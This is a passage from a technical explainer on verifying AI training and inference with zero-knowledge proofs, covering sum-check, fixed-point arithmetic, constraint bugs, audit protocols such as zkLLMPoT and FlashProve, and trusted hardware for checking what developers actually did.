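Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. Checking the claimed product C with a random list of numbers r takes three products of a matrix and a list, or about 50 million multiplications. The developer must fix C before it learns r, because otherwise it could choose errors that cancel out in the check. For example, if C had two columns and the developer knew that r was (2, 3), it could raise the first entry in a row by 3, lower the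 second by 2, and still pass.

### Sum-check and lookup tables

Freivalds' check requires reading all three matrices, which the verifier in a zero-knowledge proof is not allowed to do. The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised in the early 1990s, needs only commitments to the matrices. It proves that a long list of numbers adds up to a claimed total, and every entry of a matrix product is such a total.

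Suppose the developer has committed to the list 3, 5, 2, 7 and claims that it adds up to 17.

1. The developer adds up each half, which gives 8 and 9, and sends the line 8 + t, which equals 8 at t = 0 and 9 at t = 1. The verifier checks that 8 + 9 = 17.
2. The verifier picks a random t, say 10, where the line equals 18. The developer now mixes the two halves of its list in the same proportion, replacing 3 and 2 with 3 + 10 × (2 − 3) = −7, and 5 and 7 with 5 + 10 × (7 − 5) = 25. These two numbers must add up to 18.
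3. The developer sends the line −7 + 32t. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 18, picks t = 4 and gets 121.
4. One number is left. It is the value, at the two random points, of a polynomial that encodes the original list. The developer opens its commitment there, and the verifier checks that the value is 121.

If the developer falsely claims a total of 18, its first line must have end values that add up to 18, such as 8 + 2t. At t = 10 this line gives 28, but the shortened list adds up to 18. The developer then enters the next round with another false claim, and unless a random draw makes one of these claims true, the last claim contradicts the commitment. Each round halves the list, so a billion terms need 30 rounds. For a matrix product, each term is a product of two entries, and the lines become curves of degree two. With arithmetic modulo a prime near 2²⁵⁵, the chance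 that a false total goes undetected through 30 rounds is at most about 1 in 2²⁴⁹.

Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum later chained sum-checks through a whole computation. The developer reduces a claim about the output to a claim about the previous layer of calculations, and so on back to the inputs.

Some operations have no short equation. One is softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities using exponentials. For these, the proof system uses a public table of correct inputs and outputs, and the developer proves that every pair it used appears in the table. If the used entries, written as single numbers, are s₁, s₂ and so on, and the table holds t₁, t₂ and so on, the developer states how often it used each table entry (m₁, m₂, …) and proves that

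1/(β + s₁) + 1/(β + s₂) + … = m₁/(β + t₁) + m₂/(β + t₂) + …

for a random β. If the developer used 2 once and 5 twice, both sides equal 1/(β + 2) + 2/(β + 5). If it used 6 and the table has no 6, the term 1/(β + 6) on the left has no counterpart, and the two sides differ for nearly every β.

A table covering every possible input would be far too large, so *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits each softmax input into five parts, each with its own table of 65,536 entries. Because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, the developer can multiply the five results together and prove that the multiplication is correct as well.

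### Folding many steps into one proof

A run of a million steps would need a million proofs, and checking them all could take weeks. With recursion, the verifier needs to check only the last proof. Checking a proof is a short computation, so the developer can write the check of the first step's proof as constraints and add them to the constraints for the second step. The second proof then shows that the second step is correct and that a valid proof exists for the first. Each later proof does the same for the one before it. Each proof must also show that its step started from the committed weights that the previous step produced.

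The developer can also combine proofs in a tree. It proves each step separately, then merges the proofs in pairs until one remains, which takes 20 rounds for a million steps. Many machines can prove different steps at once, because after training the developer has the weights at every step or can recompute them.

### What a valid proof of training establishes

Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, write the claim as a relation between public and secret values. The public values are the commitments c_M and c_D. The prover must know a model M, a dataset D and two random values r and ρ such that

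c_M = Com(M; r)

c_D = Com(D; ρ)

M = Train(D)

Here Train is the public training algorithm. Its settings, seed and starting weights must be public or included in the developer's commitments. The soundness of such a proof is stronger than ordinary soundness, because anyone who can produce a valid proof must know such an M and D.

Unlike a log checked by sampling, such a proof can rule out a single undeclared change. If the developer had altered one of the 10,000 ratings or added one document, the equation M = Train(D) would almost certainly be false, and the developer would have no realistic chance of proving it, however much computing power it used.

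The relation does not establish when the developer made the commitments, how many other runs it discarded, or how it trained any earlier model the run started from.

A developer can also still pick a favourable seed, so Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, prove instead that the model is close to the mathematically best one for its data. This removes most of the seed's influence. Their method works only for convex problems, where every downhill path leads to the best value. These include logistic regression, a simple method for predicting yes or no, but not neural networks.

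### From logistic regression to language models

One early system, by Sanjam Garg and colleagues in 2023, handled logistic regression. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, a summary by one of its developers (Policharla, 2024), reports that proving training on a 4-gigabyte dataset took about 4,000 times as much work as the training itself. The proof was less than a tenth the size of the data, but still hundreds of megabytes.

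*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) extended these proofs to deep networks with a system called Kaizen. Kaizen proved the training of VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, in batches of 16 images. Because it uses recursion, the final proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to verify, however long the run. But the developer needs 15 minutes to prove each step, so a million steps proved one after another would take about 28 years. Ten thousand machines sharing the work could finish in about a day, but the total computing would not decrease, and VGG-11 is 160 times smaller than Open-1B.

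*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) reduced the proving time to 70.1 seconds per training step for a recurrent network of 12 million weights that processes text one character at a time. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every character, so the proof has to cover the calculations across the whole sequence. This time is only loosely comparable with Kaizen's because the two networks do different amounts of arithmetic per step.

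Proving training steps is still much faster for simple models. In the master's thesis *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* at Delft University of Technology, Sharma (2026) proves steps of linear and logistic regression in about 3 seconds and checks whether each training record belongs to a set that a bank has authorised. The membership check adds only 4.5 milliseconds per record.

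For some models, the developer can avoid proving the whole training process. XGBoost, a method common in fraud detection, builds a series of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Building a tree means searching for the best yes-or-no question at every branch. Melissaris and colleagues start from the finished trees instead. They trace every data point to its place at the bottom of each tree, add up the statistics from the bottom to the top, and prove that each question was the best available. Much of this work can run in parallel.

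Their system was also three to six times as fast as an earlier one for random forests, a simpler kind of tree model. But the verifier has to take part in producing the proof, and in systems of this type the proof convinces only that verifier. A bank could use it to convince its regulator, but not the general public.

For large language models, the practical starting point has been low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to fine-tune a model, meaning to train a finished model further for a particular purpose. The developer keeps the original weights fixed and trains only small additional matrices. Liao and colleagues proved that LoRA training steps were computed correctly for six models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Their system, which later papers call VeriLoRA, covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the update.

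| Source | Model | Proving time | Verifying time | Data sent to the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Image classifier, 10 million weights | 15 minutes a step | 0.13 seconds for the whole run | 1.63 MB for the whole run |
| Li and Fan | Recurrent network, 12 million weights | 70.1 seconds a step | 0.02 seconds for the whole run | 165 KB for the whole run |
| Sharma | Linear and logistic regression, up to 23 features | About 3 seconds a step | About 0.5 seconds a step | About 80 KB a step |
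| Liao and colleagues | LoRA on language models, 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds a step, plus 156 to 554 seconds for commitments | 1.9 to 3.7 seconds a step | 136 to 233 MB of commitments a step |

A LoRA step in these tests used one piece of text. At the slowest rate in the table, proving the training on 10,000 ratings would take one graphics processor 93 days. A developer could use 93 processors to finish in a day, for about $5,600 at $2.50 per processor-hour. Proving a short finishing stage is therefore already practical for a company, at least if it uses LoRA.

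Raters would struggle to check the result, though, because Liao and colleagues do not fold the steps together. A verifier would need about 10 hours and 2.3 terabytes of commitments. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports folding LoRA steps into one proof of 4 to 6 megabytes, but does not give the size of the model.

Xia and colleagues, one of whom also worked on VeriLoRA, measured its performance again. For a model with seven billion weights, proving took from 38 seconds for 64 tokens to 253 seconds for 2,048. Checking took 12 to 40 seconds, longer than in the original paper. They report that proving is 5,000 to 11,100 times slower than ordinary training, whereas the original paper implies about 1,000 times. The 11,100 figure is hard to believe because it implies that an ordinary step took 23 milliseconds, and the graphics processor they used would need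 more than 60 milliseconds for the forward pass alone, even at its top speed. They may have compared the full proof with only part of a step.

The computing for training Llama 3.1 405B cost about $77 million at the same hourly price, so proving it would cost about $77 billion even at a thousandfold slowdown. The slowdown would probably be worse for full training than for LoRA, because with LoRA the developer can commit to the large fixed part of the model once and reuse the commitment, while full training changes every weight at every step.

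### Why proving is so slow

Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying numbers of 8 or 16 bits, but many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits, and multiplying two of those takes many smaller multiplications. The witness is also far larger than the model, because it includes every intermediate value and, in training, every gradient. For one LoRA step on a model with seven billion weights, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The computation fits on a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory only because the prover works through the layers one at a time. The developer then has to commit to all this data and later open the commitments.

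Speeding up one part of a prover often just moves the delay to another part. Xia and colleagues tried four software improvements on a prover for language-model answers, which together cut its time from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. They also reviewed twenty hardware designs for faster proving. Only three had been evaluated on neural networks, all image models much simpler than a language model.

Proofs of a model's answers have advanced much faster than proofs of its training. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that proves the output of Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, bit for bit on a single graphics processor. Once the software is warmed up, a proof for a prompt of about 4,000 tokens takes around a minute and a half. The system commits to the weights beforehand, because they don't change between answers. Training changes the weights repeatedly and also requires a backward pass,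 which answering a question does not. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say in *zkLLMPoT* that proving the full training process would take too much computation for models of this type, and they prove properties of the finished model instead.

### The fixed-point copy

Proof systems compute exactly with whole numbers, while training normally uses floating-point numbers and rounds after almost every operation. Most systems therefore use fixed-point numbers. The developer picks a scale, say 256, and represents 0.62 by the whole number 158, which is 0.62 × 256 = 158.72 with the fraction dropped.

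Multiplying 158 by 158 gives 24,964, which is on a scale of 256 × 256. To get back to the original scale, the developer divides by 256 and drops the remainder, which gives 97, or about 0.379. The exact answer is 0.3844. Real systems use finer scales, but they still round differently from ordinary training software.

The proof covers a fixed-point version of the training run. If a developer trains a model in the usual way and then repeats the training in fixed-point arithmetic to make a proof, the two runs will end with different weights, and the proof will be valid only for the second model, which nobody uses. In tests by Rhyner and colleagues, runs on two chips diverged even with the same data and settings, and changing the number format is a much bigger disturbance.

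The proof applies to the model in use only if the developer releases the fixed-point model. For decision trees, Melissaris and colleagues found that their fixed-point version came within 1% of the accuracy of standard XGBoost. A fixed-point run also gives the verifier a single correct sequence of results to check.

Xia and colleagues list as an open question whether number formats that suit proofs are accurate enough for training language models. Open-1B shows that a model of modest size can learn mostly in 8-bit integers, which a proof system can represent without rounding. Its remaining floating-point operations would still be difficult to handle in a proof.

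A developer could also write the chip's own rounding rules as constraints. That would add checks to almost every operation, and the constraints would have to include the hidden order in which the chip adds numbers.

### Proofs that tolerate rounding

*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) changes the protocol instead of the computation, so that each check passes if the two sides agree to within a tolerance δ. The verifier can then conclude that the claimed total is within some larger distance Δ of the true one. Both parties can use ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and the protocol works with any number format that is precise enough.

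A tolerance helps cheats as well. In the original protocol, a false claim survives a round only through a lucky draw. With approximate checks, a dishonest prover can make its error a little smaller in every round, until what is left fits inside the tolerance. Bitan and colleagues proved a limit on how fast this can happen. For a sum with v rounds and curves of degree d, the chance that the verifier accepts an error of Δ is roughly

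vd/|S| + 2ᵛ × ((v + 1)δ/Δ)^(1/c)

where |S| is the number of values the verifier can draw. The constant c is about 2d if the parties calculate with complex numbers and about 3d with real ones.

Because of the factor 2ᵛ, the protocol needs very high precision. For example, a sum of 4,096 products, which can occur when large matrices are multiplied, has 12 rounds and degree two. To bring the second term of the formula down to one half with complex numbers, the tolerance has to be about 6 × 10¹⁶ times smaller than the error the verifier wants to exclude. Most training uses 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, and even 64-bit floating-point numbers have only about 16 decimal digits, so the parties would need extended precision. A chance of one half is still poor protection. The parties could lower it by repeating the protocol with fresh random numbers, though this would take more computation.

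Bitan and colleagues left open how to extend the method from single sums to whole computations. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) extends it to circuits, which are computations made of layers of additions and multiplications. The verifier always accepts an honest claim within Δ₀ of the exact output and, with high probability, rejects any claim more than Δ away. To stop errors from growing as the proof moves back through the layers, the protocol sets the tolerances in reverse, starting from the inputs. Apart from running the circuit, the prover's work grows only slightly faster than the circuit's size.

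These theorems do not yet give a developer a way to prove a training run. Das and colleagues report no measurements. Their method needs public limits on the size of the values in the circuit, and the number of digits it requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. A circuit for training would have very many layers, because each step starts from the result of the one before. The developer would also have to approximate functions such as softmax with additions and multiplications.

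Das and colleagues' verifier checks whether the output is close to the exact one, but over a long run even honest floating-point training may not be close to the exact result, because early rounding errors grow. The developer could instead prove each step separately, with a small tolerance for each, but it could then steer the small deviations so that they add up, as with the tolerances in TAO. Bitan and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that if a prover can steer its rounding errors, somebody has to work out how far the final result can move.

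Practical proof systems for general numerical programs have begun to appear. *Spain* (DeStefano, Golub and colleagues, 2026) presents one whose constraints need to hold only approximately, and reports that it outperforms natural alternatives by several orders of magnitude. This could greatly reduce the computation needed to prove training, but a trainer could still steer the result within the tolerance.

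### Errors in the constraints

A proof shows only that the constraints hold. If the developer or the maker of the proof software leaves one out, a false claim can have a valid proof.

The fixed-point division above is an example. To prove that 24,964 divided by 256 is 97, the developer supplies the result q and the remainder r, and the constraints require

24,964 = q × 256 + r

They must also require r to lie between 0 and 255. Without this condition, the developer could choose q = 0 and r = 24,964, and the product of 0.62 and 0.62 would become zero. The developer could choose almost any other result too, because in arithmetic modulo a prime some r will always fit. By repeating this in enough places, it could give the model whatever weights it liked.

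Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, point out that missing constraints have already let attackers forge transactions in deployed systems. Developers are constantly tempted to remove constraints because having fewer makes proving faster. In the paper's tests on proofs of models' answers, up to 48.7% of the constraints were unnecessary, and removing them cut proving time by up to 72.8%.

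Deciding which constraints are safe to remove is difficult. Suppose the constraints are x + y = 10, x between 0 and 10, and y between 0 and 10. The equation and either range imply the other range, so the developer can drop one range. If it drops both, x can be 1,000 and y can be −990. Xue and colleagues built a tool that removes a constraint only if the remaining ones still imply it.

Melissaris and colleagues report that earlier proofs for machine learning allowed a prover to exploit overflow, where a number grows past the prime modulus and wraps around to a small value. Modulo 97, for instance, 10 × 10 is 3. They add checks that keep every value in range.

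In his thesis, Sharma fixed an error in a verifier for linear regression that could have made it accept a false step. His system still has a gap. It uses one commitment to the data for the training proof and another for the check that the records are authorised, but it does not ensure that both contain the same data. Xia and colleagues altered the weights in one public prover for language models and found that it still accepted the proofs, because its code did not tie the weight values to the claim.

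None of these faults would be visible in the proof. Before relying on a proof, the verifier needs the full list of constraints and someone competent to compare it with the declared training code. The 10,000 raters would have to trust that person's comparison.

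## Proofs about the finished model instead of its training

A developer can avoid the computation needed for a proof of training by committing to the finished weights and proving a fact about them, such as their score on a test. The time this proof takes doesn't depend on the number of training steps, but the proof doesn't show how the developer produced the weights.

For some claims this matters little. If a developer says that its model predicts public opinion, testing it on people the developer never surveyed gives more direct evidence than a flawless training record. But no test score can settle whether the developer counted each of the 10,000 ratings once.

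### Committing before the test

Liang and colleagues built zkLLMPoT (October 2026) for tests of this kind. An audit goes as follows:

1. The auditor fixes the objective, which is the formula that turns the model's output into a score, and the range of scores it will accept.
2. The developer writes the model's design and the objective as constraints, and commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test sequences and sends them to the developer.
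4. The developer runs the committed model on them and commits to the score and to the output of every layer.
5. The developer proves the score with a chain of sum-checks, one layer at a time.
6. The auditor checks the proof against the commitments and makes sure that the score lies in the accepted range.

In symbols, the developer proves that

v = L(f(θ, S))

where θ stands for the weights, S for the test sequences, f for the model's forward pass, L for the objective and v for the score. The usual objective is the loss, which is low if the model gave a high probability to each word that actually came next. An auditor can substitute other formulas. A very low loss on one private document, for example, suggests that the model memorised it.

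Because the developer commits to the weights in step 2, it cannot train the model on the questions it receives in step 3. This helps only if the questions are new. A developer may have trained on a public test months before the audit, and it can train its next model on any question an auditor has already used. It can also withdraw a model that fails and submit another, so a public register of models should list failed audits too.

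On one A100 graphics processor, proving a score on 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Softmax accounts for more than half of the time for the smaller models. The auditor checks the proof in less than half a second. The developer also needs a little over two minutes per billion weights to compute the commitment, but can reuse it in later audits.

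These timings cover the principal operations, not a complete circuit. Liang and colleagues measured the operations separately on made-up numbers of the right dimensions, estimated some timings by interpolation, and added them up, so a complete proof could take longer. Even so, proving training takes far longer than proving a test. At these rates, proving a test of the largest model on 1,000 texts would take one processor about a day and a half, while proving LoRA training on 10,000 ratings would take about 93 days.

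The name zkLLMPoT is misleading, because "PoT" stands for "proof of training" but the constraints leave out the backward pass and the optimizer. Liang and colleagues say that their protocol does not bind the model to its training. A developer who trained on half the ratings, or on invented ones, can pass if the model scores well enough.

A score also measures performance only on the kind of text in the test. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which extra training on specialised text cut the loss on biomedical writing from 1.32 to 0.99 but raised the loss on the model's original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63. A developer who chose the test could report only the improvement.

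### Tying the data to the weights

In ZkAudit, which Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues presented in 2024, the developer publishes commitments to the dataset and the weights, with a proof that the weights came from training on that dataset. Outsiders can then ask for the result of a function F of the data or the weights, and the developer publishes the result with a proof that it comes from computing F on the committed values.

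In the ratings example, someone could ask how many of the 10,000 ratings came from people over 60. A publisher could ask for the committed document that most resembles its book. This would be more useful than a Merkle proof of absence, which a developer could get around by deleting a single comma from the book, but the developer would have to prove that it had compared the book with every document.

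Each answer reveals some of the data, so a person allowed to ask any question could ask for one rater's rating after another until the whole dataset was public. The developer and its auditors therefore have to agree on which questions are allowed, and a developer with something to hide will want to allow only a few.

The main obstacle is the time it takes to prove training. According to Liang and colleagues, ZkAudit needs 328 seconds to prove one training step of MobileNet v2, an image classifier with 3.5 million weights, although the proof is 9 kilobytes and takes 6 milliseconds to check. A hundred steps would take about nine hours, and MobileNet v2 is several hundred times smaller than the smallest of the four language models in their main comparison.

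Some properties can't be proved without evidence about the training itself. Differential privacy, for example, guarantees that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the chance of any result. Developers achieve it by adding random noise during training, and the finished weights do not show whether they did. Ali Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues built a proof of differential privacy in 2024. Liang and colleagues put the proving time at 100 hours for a logistic regression with 41,000 weights, and the auditor has to stay online throughout.

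### Weights close to the best possible

For simple models, a developer can link the weights to the committed data without proving any training steps. Tan and colleagues' proofs of "optimum vicinity" do this by showing that the weights are close to the best ones for that data.

Let L(w) be the average loss on the data for weights w. Suppose that L is convex and that its slope changes by at least μ for every unit of distance. The slope is zero at the best weights w*. At a distance d from w*, it is therefore at least μd. If the slope at the developer's weights has size g, then

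distance from w to w* ≤ g/μ

The developer commits to the data and weights and proves in zero knowledge that g is below some limit. This takes one pass through the data, however many steps the training took.

For the model whose single weight w predicts the share of raters who approve, the loss is half the squared error, so the slope at w is w − 0.62 and μ is 1. A developer who proves that the slope lies between −0.001 and 0.001 has shown that the weight lies between 0.619 and 0.621. If the developer had searched for a favourable seed and trained on a sample with 66% approval, the slope on all 10,000 ratings would be 0.04, and the developer could not produce a valid proof. The developer could still have trained on different data with the same best weight, but the resulting model would be practically the same.

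The argument fails for neural networks for two reasons, which the loss (w² − 1)² illustrates. This loss is zero at w = 1 and w = −1, but its slope is also zero at w = 0, where the loss is 1, so a small slope does not show that the weight is near a best one. The developer can also choose between the two best weights, 1 and −1. A large network has an enormous number of such alternatives, and two with the same training loss may answer new questions differently.

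### Measuring a gap between groups

An auditor can also ask for proof that a model works equally well for different groups of people. Suppose that 8,000 of the 10,000 raters are under 60 and that 65% of them approve of an answer, while 50% of the 2,000 older raters do. That makes 5,200 + 1,000 = 6,200 approvals, so the model with one weight predicts 0.62 for everybody. A developer could also train a model with a separate weight for each age group. Three reasonable definitions of the gap give very different results:

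| Definition of the gap between the groups | One prediction of 0.62 | Predictions of 0.65 and 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two predictions | 0 points | 15 points |
| Difference between the two errors | 9 points | 0 points |
| Difference between the two average losses | 0.073 | 0.046 |

The error is the distance between the prediction and the group's real approval rate. For the first model, it is 3 points for younger raters and 12 for older ones. Predicting 0.575 for everyone would bring the first and second gaps to zero, but only by being 7.5 points off for each group.

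The gap in the last row resembles the fairness check that Liang and colleagues propose, which subtracts one group's loss from the other's. The gap stays above zero even when both predictions are exactly right, because older raters are evenly split and so harder to predict. The developer could close it only by making its predictions for younger raters worse. Liang and colleagues' formula uses total loss, so the auditor also has to give both groups the same amount of text. Otherwise the group with more text will usually have the larger loss, however accurate the predictions are.

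Suppose the auditor chooses the difference between the errors as the measure and allows at most 10 points. The model that predicts 0.62 for everybody has a gap of 9 points and passes. Suppose also that half of the older raters live in cities, where 62% of them approve, and the other half in the countryside, where 38% do. If the developer chooses the test data and takes older raters only from the cities, the error for them is zero, and the model looks slightly better for older people than for younger ones. If a farmers' association chooses the data and takes older raters only from the countryside, the error for them is 24 points, the gap is 21, and the model fails. All three tests use real ratings and the same committed weights, and each result could have a valid proof.

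A random sample avoids this kind of selection but adds noise. With 100 randomly chosen older raters, the measured approval rate is typically off by about 5 points, enough to turn a pass into a fail. An auditor who draws several samples can then keep the one it prefers, as a developer can with seeds. To prevent this, the auditor could commit to a long list of eligible raters and a sample size before it sees the weights, then use a public randomness beacon to draw the sample after the developer has committed. Someone still has to decide who belongs on the list and which definition applies, and a proof doesn't help with either decision.

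### Claims about every possible input

A test on a sample cannot show that a model never does something. It therefore cannot show that a model is robust, meaning that small changes to an input, such as a slightly different income on a loan application, never change its decision.

For a simple formula, the developer can prove this directly. Suppose a bank computes the score 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ and grants a loan if the score is at least 1. If each input can change by at most 0.1, the score can change by at most 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. A customer with a score of 1.2 would still get the loan after any such change. The bank can prove this bound in zero knowledge, without revealing the numbers 0.5 and 0.3.

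In a neural network, the same calculation has to pass a range of possible values through each layer. It assumes the worst case at every layer, so the range usually soon becomes too wide to be informative. FairProof, which Chhavi Yadav and colleagues published in 2024, works with small networks. It gives each customer a certificate showing how far their details could vary before a change in a sensitive attribute such as sex might alter the decision, and a proof that the company computed the certificate from its committed weights.

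For a language model, an auditor could try to list every variant of a question. A question with ten words, each with two synonyms, has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions. At 50 seconds per proof, one processor would need about 34 days to cover this question.

### Proving which model answered

A test result is of little use to the public if the company then serves a different model. Provable inference (inference means running a finished model) addresses this problem. The company publishes a commitment to its weights once, and can then supply with each reply a proof that the committed model produces that text from that prompt.

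In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype developed with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes two ways a user can get a reply from the wrong source: a routing service may secretly substitute another model to save money, and an attacker may tamper with the text on its way. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that such proofs would also help a company notice insiders who had altered a model it was serving.

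The team tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture of experts, meaning that it contains many smaller networks and uses only a few for each token. The work of proving depends on only the roughly 17 billion weights that are active at a time. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the company needs about 39 minutes to compute the commitment, which it can then use for roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and a customer can check it in 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one.

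*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that one H100 takes about 222 seconds to prove 24 requests together, or 111 tokens a second. A single request takes about a minute. The customer can read the reply at once and receive the proof a few minutes later. At $2.50 per H100-hour, proving costs a little over $6 per million tokens.

Progress has been fast. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve would need about nine seconds at its full rate.

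Proving still takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much processor time as vLLM, a common program for running language models, needs for the same text. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this comparison is with reading a prompt. The overhead compared with writing is smaller, because a model can read a prompt in parallel but has to write its reply one token at a time.

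A valid proof helps only a customer who knows which commitment to expect. Ticong notes that customers must get the commitment from a trusted party that vouches for the model, because a company that swapped the model could also swap the commitment. The public register could supply it. A proof also covers only the tokens selected for checking. The main benchmark checked one generated token per request, though checking every token of the reply made no measurable difference in speed.

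FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain. It works only for mixture-of-experts models, and it hides the weights but not the model's design. Infobae adds that the time taken to produce a proof might reveal something about the weights, a risk that this version does not address.

### The integer copy

FlashProve proves replies from a copy of Maverick that uses integer arithmetic and 4-bit weights and always picks the most likely next token. Ordinary services use floating-point arithmetic and often choose tokens partly at random. This creates the same mismatch as a fixed-point copy of a training run. Ticong reports that when the team compared the copy with 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference, none matched the copy's first choice at every position. Even if the two versions agreed on 99% of tokens, only about one in 150 500-token replies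 would match throughout.

A company that wants exact proofs must therefore serve the integer copy itself. The team also offers a looser rule that accepts tokens close to the copy's top-ranked token. But this rule gives a dishonest company some room to steer the text, and the customer has to judge whether the limits are tight enough.

Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next*, an independent project despite its name, that each missing proof reveals a little about the model's hidden calculations to outsiders. An honest company cannot produce a proof for an ordinary reply that drifts away from the integer copy, and whether a reply drifts depends on those calculations.

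Song proposes leaving the company's software unchanged and recording the inputs and outputs of the calculations it runs. The prover shows that a random sample of these calculations is correct to within the rounding error of a single operation. Each check starts from the recorded inputs, so small errors do not build up from one checked calculation to the next. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, similarly record the calculations in a Merkle tree and open a few random paths. This reduced proving times from minutes to milliseconds in tests that included Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights.

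Sampling can miss moderate cheating, as it can with training logs. At Song's default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. To lower that limit to a tenth, the prover needs 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times the work. The default is strict enough to catch a company that sends a whole request to a cheaper model, which is probably the most common temptation, but it would not stop someone from changing a few politically sensitive sentences.

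Companies often insert hidden instructions before a customer's question, and these can also change a model's manner and opinions without changing its weights. Song's design commits to these instructions as well and keeps them secret.

### What the computer-checked proofs cover

FlashProve gives its security arguments for completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. It also includes a verifier written in Lean and a proof that this verifier accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. This verifier is slow, so customers would normally use a faster one written in C++. The two agreed on every test proof, but this does not rule out a forged proof that fools only the fast one.

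According to Help Net Security, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so people still have to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper's claims. A proof of training requires the same kind of comparison between its constraints and the declared code, though Lean makes the statements more precise.

Nobody has formally verified the prover. That matters less for soundness, because a sound verifier rejects false claims whatever program produced them. A faulty prover could still fail to produce proofs for honest replies or leak information about the weights, and the company bears most of that risk.

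### One commitment for the test and the replies

A developer might use zkLLMPoT to prove that its model passes a fairness test, then attach FlashProve proofs to the model's replies. A customer could not tell from the commitments whether both proofs concern the same model, because zkLLMPoT's commitments rely on elliptic curves and FlashProve's on hashes, so the same weights would have two unrelated commitments. The two systems also round the weights differently, so strictly speaking the proofs would concern two different models.

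An auditor could avoid the problem by using FlashProve for the test as well. It would send its questions to the committed model, receive the replies with their proofs, and calculate the score itself, since the replies are not secret. For 1,000 questions, each totaling 1,024 tokens with its reply, proving would take one H100 about two and a half hours and cost less than $7. Checking the proofs one after another would take the auditor under five hours. Customers could then check that the proofs for their own replies contain the commitment from the audit.

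## Hardware and network witnesses for the largest training runs

A valid proof of training shows that running the declared algorithm on the committed data produces the committed weights. It doesn't show who did the computing or what other models the developer trained. Suppose the developer in the ratings example proves all 100 steps, then spends an afternoon training a copy of the finished model on ratings from its own shareholders and sells the copy to a government. The proof is still valid because it covers only the original model.

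To find the second model, a verifier needs evidence about machines as well as numbers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks: that the declared models were produced as the developer claims, that they have the required properties, that nobody used the known data centres for anything undeclared, and that there are no hidden data centres. The paper considers agreements between states that may be determined to cheat, and computing that uses thousands of AI chips for months.

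### What a sealed chip attests

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a chip. Allen and colleagues give its two main properties as isolation and remote attestation. Isolation means that the owner of the computer cannot read or alter what the sealed program is doing, because the hardware encrypts the program's memory with keys that the operating system never holds. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere find out which program is running:

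1. The chip contains a secret signing key, and its maker has signed a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When a program starts in the sealed part, the hardware hashes the software that it loads. This hash is called the measurement.
3. The verifier sends a random number that it uses only once, so that the developer cannot replay an old answer.
4. The chip signs the measurement together with the random number.
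5. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates back to the maker, and compares the measurement with the hash of the program it expects.

The measurement covers the software at launch but not the data the program reads later. To attest a training run, the program has to hash the starting weights and every batch, carry out the training steps, and sign a statement containing these hashes and a hash of the final weights. Someone also has to read the program to make sure it accepts no other data. The program could also draw the seed, which would stop the developer from choosing it directly, but the developer could still restart the program until they liked the result.

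Many older graphics processors (GPUs) have no sealed part. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a way to use them by pairing them with an ordinary processor that has one. The sealed program holds the model, the optimizer state and the random numbers, while the GPU does the heavy work of calculating gradients. The sealed program then repeats a random sample of the GPU's work to check it. The system is designed for differential privacy, which requires adding random noise during training. The developer cannot skip the noise because the sealed program adds it.

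### Whom the verifier has to trust

Chip makers developed this technology largely for customers who rent computers and do not want the operator to see their data. When it is used to check training, the operator is often the developer, which keeps the machines in its own building and has a reason to tamper with them. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, states that current products offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. The chips would also need enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it.

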